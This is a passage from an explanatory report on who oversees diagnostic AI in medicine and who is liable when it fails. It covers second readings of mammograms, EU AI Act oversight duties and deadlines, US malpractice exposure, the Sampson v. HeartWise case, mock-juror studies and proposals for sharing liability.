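A different radiologist should therefore read the images, together with any earlier mammograms, and record her opinion before she sees the AI's score, its marks or the first radiologist's decision. The programme can put the case into her ordinary list so that she doesn't know which woman asked for a review. Otherwise she might recall a woman just because the woman seemed worried. After recording her opinion, she should look at the AI's output in case it marked something she missed.

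Two weeks would be a reasonable limit for a woman without symptoms. That leaves time to fit the reading into normal work, and the wait is unlikely to affect her treatment if she has cancer. The programme should pay, since the reading takes little time and a fee would discourage poorer women. If she wants a third opinion, she can ask for copies of her images and take them to a private radiologist at her own expense.

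If the new reading is also clear, the letter should say that two radiologists have found nothing suspicious, that screening still misses some cancers, and that the woman should see a doctor about any change in her breasts. If the new radiologist sees something suspicious, the radiologist should discuss it with a third who has all the earlier results. They shouldn't count the AI's low score as a reason not to recall the woman, because she asked them to check whether the AI had made a mistake. If they still can't agree, the programme should invite her for more images, because a missed cancer could harm her much more than a false alarm, which would mean some anxiety and another appointment.

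The programme should also record every requested reading and its result. If these readings reveal several cancers in mammograms that the AI scored as low risk, the programme should review the mammograms of similar women who did not request a reading.

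## Who must oversee the AI, and who answers when oversight fails?

From 2 August 2028, EU law will require manufacturers of diagnostic AI devices to design them so that people can oversee them, and hospitals to assign competent staff to do so. The United States has no equivalent general duty. If a patient is harmed, the clinician and the hospital are easier to sue than the manufacturer, because it is hard to prove that the software was at fault.

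### What the manufacturer must build in

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). It lists what the person overseeing the system must be able to do but leaves the design to the manufacturer, so the second column below only gives examples of what mammography software might offer.

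| What the person must be able to do | A possible design |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and notice malfunctions | A list of the cancers it tends to miss, and a warning when an image is unlike those in its tests |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Marks that appear only after the radiologist has recorded her own reading |
| Interpret the output correctly | A note that a score of 8 out of 10 does not mean an 80% chance of cancer |
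| Disregard, override or reverse the output | A reject button that takes no more work than the accept button |
| Stop the system | A control that switches it off without blocking access to the images |

The manufacturer can build these measures into the product or tell the hospital to put them in place.

The second requirement is unusual because it writes a psychological finding into law. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on manufacturers doesn't adequately address the design and working conditions that cause the bias. The experiments support this criticism, since wrong advice misled even Qazi's AI-trained physicians. A radiologist warned by the manufacturer about automation bias still depends on the hospital for more time per scan.

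### What the hospital must do

Article 26 of the AI Act requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", as quoted by the AI Act Service Desk. This is close to the four conditions for meaningful review described earlier, except that the article doesn't mention time. A court or regulator could treat time as part of "support", but the Act sets no minimum time.

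Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, write that the hospital must also follow the manufacturer's instructions, monitor how the system works and keep its logs. Where the hospital controls the input data, it must make sure they are representative. A hospital that sends images from an unsuitable scanner to the software could therefore be in breach even if its radiologists are excellent.

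The Act requires logs to be kept for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. Six months would be too short for cancer screening, because a cancer that the AI missed may not cause symptoms for a year or more. By then the hospital could have deleted the record of the software's output.

Breaking these rules can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, although each country decides to what extent it will fine public bodies. In an EU study that Dennstädt and colleagues cite, only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act. In their guide, Dennstädt and colleagues tell hospitals to assess how high-risk AI affects fundamental rights, but Article 27 requires this only for systems in Annex III, which leaves out most diagnostic devices.

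### When the duties start

The original Act would have applied these rules to medical devices from August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them by a year, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| Now | Hospitals and manufacturers must support their staff's AI literacy |
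| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission to specify where device law can replace parts of the AI Act |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III systems, such as software that sorts emergency calls |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties, including Articles 14 and 26, for diagnostic devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities |

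The Omnibus also weakened the AI literacy duty that already applies. Hospitals must take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

Many products will be exempt from the 2028 deadline, because the high-risk rules apply to a model already on the market only if its design changes significantly after that date. A company that first sells a mammography program in June 2028 could still sell the same program to a private clinic in 2033 without meeting Article 14, and the clinic would have no duties under Article 26 when using it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, but it is less clear whether "public authorities" covers every public hospital.

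This exemption gives manufacturers a reason to avoid major redesigns, including some that would make their products safer. But medical software changes often, so many products will probably lose the exemption within a few years.

The European Commission can also limit Article 14 for medical devices where device law already gives equal or better protection, as long as overall protection does not fall. Device law requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of user error, so the Commission might decide that some of Article 14 is redundant. It can't use this power to limit Article 26, so the hospital's duties are less likely to be narrowed than the manufacturer's.

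### American hospitals answer afterwards

No American federal law requires every hospital to assign a competent person to oversee its diagnostic AI. The FDA regulates the device and its manufacturer. The agency's rules on decision support cover whether a doctor can review the basis for a recommendation, but they don't require her employer to give her time to do so. Some states go further. Texas, for example, requires practitioners to review the records that AI creates.

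An American hospital's main legal reason to oversee AI is therefore fear of a lawsuit. Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, told Tanner that healthcare providers are liable in most states when something goes wrong with an AI tool.

The European approach sets out hospitals' duties before anyone is hurt, but patients receive nothing from fines under the AI Act. To get compensation, a European patient must go to court separately, under national law or the EU's rules on defective products.

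### One missed cancer, three defendants

Take again the man whose chest scan the AI and a radiologist both cleared. Fourteen months later, he learns that he has advanced lung cancer, and the tumour was visible on the first scan. The rules vary between countries and between American states, but in outline he could sue three parties:

| Defendant | What he must prove | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
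| The radiologist | A reasonably competent radiologist would have found the tumour or ordered more tests | Readings of the first scan by radiologists who don't know the outcome |
| The hospital | A clinician it answers for was negligent, or the hospital itself was careless in choosing, testing, staffing or monitoring the AI | Local test results, reading schedules and earlier complaints |
| The manufacturer | The software had a defective design or inadequate warnings | The stored output, the software version and results for similar patients |

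A radiologist can't defend herself simply by pointing out that the AI agreed with her. A court will ask what a competent colleague would have done with the same scan and the same software. If most radiologists come to rely on an accurate program, that standard may change, and refusing to use the program might even look careless.

The man must also show that the failure made a difference, whichever of the three he sues. Suppose that 45 of 100 patients like him would survive if doctors found the cancer at the first scan, and 20 would survive if they found it 14 months later. The delay would then explain 25 of the 80 deaths, or 31%. If he dies, his family probably can't prove that the delay more likely than not killed him, even if everyone agrees that the radiologist was careless, though some American states allow compensation for the lost chance of survival. If 70 would have survived with the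 earlier diagnosis, the delay would explain 50 of the 80 deaths, or 63%, and the family would have a much better case.

The claim against the manufacturer has two further difficulties. One missed tumour doesn't prove a defect, so the man would need evidence that the program performed worse than it should have, perhaps on a particular scanner. He would also have to show that the radiologist would have acted on a correct alarm. The manufacturer could point to the lung pathology trial, where pathologists often kept a wrong diagnosis after seeing the AI's correct one, and argue that a better program would not have saved him.

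European law is about to make such claims easier. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Patients must show that the software was defective and harmed them, but need not prove that the company was careless. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. In the United States, federal law blocks many claims over devices approved through the FDA's strictest process, but generally not claims over 510(k) devices, which include most medical AI.

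### A death after a "normal" heart screening

There are still few precedents. The closest is *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (Justia), an Alabama case about software that applied fixed rules. The judgment does not call the software AI, but the dispute would be much the same if it were.

In August 2015, Joshua Sampson, aged 29, went to a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, to find out whether he had inherited the heart defect that had killed his father. The clinic used a screening program licensed from HeartWise, a Texas company. Clinic staff ran the tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise. The company entered them into its software, which labelled each result "normal" or "abnormal". No doctor at HeartWise reviewed the report.

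The report listed the measurements from Sampson's heart ultrasound as normal. One of the clinic's doctors later testified that nobody had interpreted the actual images before Sampson died. According to his mother, a nurse practitioner told him in effect that he had a clean bill of health. He collapsed and died 17 days later from an inherited condition that thickens the heart muscle.

His widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors. The trial court rejected all her claims without a trial, and in May 2023 the Alabama Supreme Court brought two of them back:

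| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence by HeartWise | Rejected | No evidence that HeartWise had failed in its own tasks |
| Fraud by HeartWise | Returned to the trial court | Evidence that its website had helped persuade Sampson to go |
| Negligence by the clinic and doctors | Returned to the trial court | They had never asked the court to reject this claim |
| Fraud by the clinic | Rejected | No evidence that the waiting-room materials had changed his decision |

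The fraud claim against the developer, HeartWise, survived, although Bettelheim reports that the company escaped liability because its licence left medical decisions to doctors. The licence did matter to the negligence claim, because it made the clinic responsible for diagnosis and care. But the court also said that HeartWise was responsible for entering the data correctly and for having accurate rules in its software. Neither the widow nor her experts had said that either was wrong, and one of the experts, a cardiologist, expressly declined to criticise HeartWise.

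He blamed the clinic for using the program on Sampson at all. He testified that it was built for people in their fifties and looked for conditions that almost never occur at 29. A rule limiting the program to suitable patients might have protected Sampson better than a closer reading of the report, if the clinic had sent him to a cardiologist instead.

The court did not decide whether the advertising was false or whether anyone's negligence caused the death. In practice, future claimants must identify what was wrong with the software and find an expert who will say so. A company whose AI proposes a diagnosis may find it harder than HeartWise did to argue that it left diagnosis to the doctor.

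### What mock jurors think of a doctor who overrules the AI

Most malpractice claims never reach a jury, but lawyers settle them partly by guessing what a jury would do. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes simulated trials that Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues used to test what juries would do. In one case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a CT scan and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, the radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died.

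Jurors were more likely to side with the patient if the AI had flagged the abnormality the radiologist missed than if the AI had missed it too. When the AI had flagged it, 72.9% sided with the patient in the brain case and 78.7% in the cancer case. Many jurors also sided with the patient when the AI had missed it, so these percentages alone don't show how much the AI's result affected their decisions.

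The jurors' reaction is partly reasonable. An alarm gives the radiologist a reason to look again, so missing the bleed after an alarm can be worse than missing it without one. But the jurors saw only a case where the alarm was correct. Jurors who don't know how many alarms are false may think the doctor ignored a warning that is almost always right.

Bernstein's team found that fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they learned the AI's error rate. Hospitals therefore have a legal as well as a clinical reason to measure how often their software is wrong. The most useful figure for a jury would be the share of similar alarms that turn out to be false, rather than the program's overall accuracy.

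The researchers also found that double-checking the AI's results could reduce a doctor's risk of losing a malpractice case and make jurors more likely to think she had met her duty of care. This suggests that jurors judge how carefully the doctor worked as well as whether she was right. The finding doesn't show that a second check would catch more errors, and a doctor could repeat a reading mainly to have evidence for court.

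Bettelheim reports that researchers at Johns Hopkins University also found that people consistently hold physicians more liable than the AI's vendor, the health system or regulators. The researchers think this is because the physician appears to control how the technology is used. In the thyroid example, and probably in many hospitals, the physician has much less control than she appears to.

### Who should pay?

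In November 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) called for state and federal laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance. If a hospital or insurer requires doctors to use a particular product, the AMA says that organisation should be liable for the harm the product causes.

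The best argument for this policy is that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the error. Bettelheim gives the AMA's example of an AI that makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. The doctor may be unable to check what data the software used. Holding her liable won't fix the missing data, but the company or the hospital might fix it if they were liable instead.

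The weakness of the policy lies in the words "as intended". Most diagnostic software is intended for use alongside a doctor's own judgement. If a doctor approves its output without looking, she has arguably not used it as intended, and the shield should not protect her. A law that failed to say this would remove one of her reasons to check. (The threat of liability may be a weak reason anyway, since neither full nor equal responsibility improved physicians' diagnoses in Liu and Wu's experiment.)

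In the UK, the Medical Protection Society, which supports doctors facing claims, has warned that clinicians could become a "liability sink", meaning a person who takes the blame for a system she can't inspect or control. This is a strong objection to the way hospitals often use a clinician in the loop, because her signature can make the arrangement look safe even when she has little chance of finding a mistake. Doctors employed by NHS hospitals face less financial risk, because the hospital normally pays the compensation, but their professional regulator can still investigate them.

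Hospitals want developers to monitor the software, partly because hospitals can't see inside it to find its flaws. They also worry that AI agents, which can act as well as advise, could leave the hospitals' protected systems and expose patients' records. Anderson told Tanner that health systems and the leading AI companies are in a "standoff" over who will control such agents and answer for them.

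However, hospitals, not manufacturers, control many of the conditions that make oversight work, such as how many scans a radiologist reads in an hour and whether anyone investigates her complaints about the software. A hospital that set an impossible schedule shouldn't be able to pass the whole claim to the manufacturer.

Device makers reply that they can't supervise every use of their products. HeartWise compared its software to an X-ray machine, which gives doctors information but leaves them to interpret it. The comparison is fair for software that reports a measurement, but weaker for software that gives a diagnosis and has a better record than the doctor reading it. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to generative AI and avoid monitoring rules that impose the same burden regardless of a product's risk. That position is sensible for a program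 that drafts routine letters, but not for one that rules out cancer.

No single answer suits every case, because the cause of the same missed tumour can differ:

- If the AI flagged the tumour and the radiologist dismissed it without opening the scan, she should answer for it.
- If the hospital gave her 90 seconds per scan after she had warned that this was unsafe, the hospital should.
- If the manufacturer knew that the program missed tumours on that type of scanner and didn't warn its customers, the manufacturer should.

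More than one of these will often be true, and a court may have to divide the damages. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts are starting to hold AI companies responsible for what their systems do. Companies whose products act with less supervision may have to accept that responsibility. Doctronic has already bought malpractice insurance, and Anderson said that Utah was considering shared liability.

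### How the fear of a lawsuit changes the check

Liability, which is meant to make people more careful, can lead doctors to order tests that patients don't need. In the screening example at the start, 90 of the 585 alarms are correct. Suppose a radiologist who looks closely can dismiss 400 of the 495 false alarms, but also wrongly dismisses five of the correct ones. If she instead orders another test after every alarm, she finds those five patients but sends 400 healthy people for unnecessary tests, or 80 for each extra patient found. That might be worthwhile for a fast-growing cancer. But she has a reason to order the tests even when they aren't worthwhile, because any of the five could sue her for a missed diagnosis, while the 400 will rarely sue over an unnecessary scan. Bernstein told Bettelheim that he worries about this kind of defensive medicine.

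The legal pressure is weaker when the AI misses a cancer, which is when a careful human is most needed. Jurors are more lenient toward a radiologist who missed it too, so the AI's all-clear gives her some legal protection. The eye-tracking study found that readers were already searching slightly less in that situation. Fear of a lawsuit pushes her to accept alarms, most of which may be false, more than it pushes her to look for what the software overlooked.

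Hospitals can reduce this pressure by recording the AI's error rate so that a court will see it, and by letting the radiologist give a short reason for dismissing an alarm, such as "scar unchanged since 2022". The note takes a few seconds and gives a jury something to judge besides the outcome. As in the thyroid example, the hospital should ask for a note whether she accepts or dismisses the alarm.

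A hospital may also keep a reviewer mainly so that someone else will take the blame. Suppose it has 100,000 scans a year. Doctors would need about 8,300 hours to read them at five minutes each, but only about 280 hours to approve AI reports at ten seconds each. Quick approval still puts a doctor's name on every report, and in Europe the hospital might argue that no decision was solely automated. If courts treat quick approval the same as a full reading, the hospital saves about 8,000 hours a year while the doctor carries the risk.

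Courts and regulators can discourage this by asking for evidence that the reviewer could change the result. They could look at how much time she had, how often she overruled the software and how many planted errors she caught in tests. From August 2028, Article 26 will give European regulators grounds to demand some of this evidence, and patients may be able to cite a breach when they sue. If a hospital can't show that its reviewer had a realistic chance of catching the error, it should bear the liability itself.
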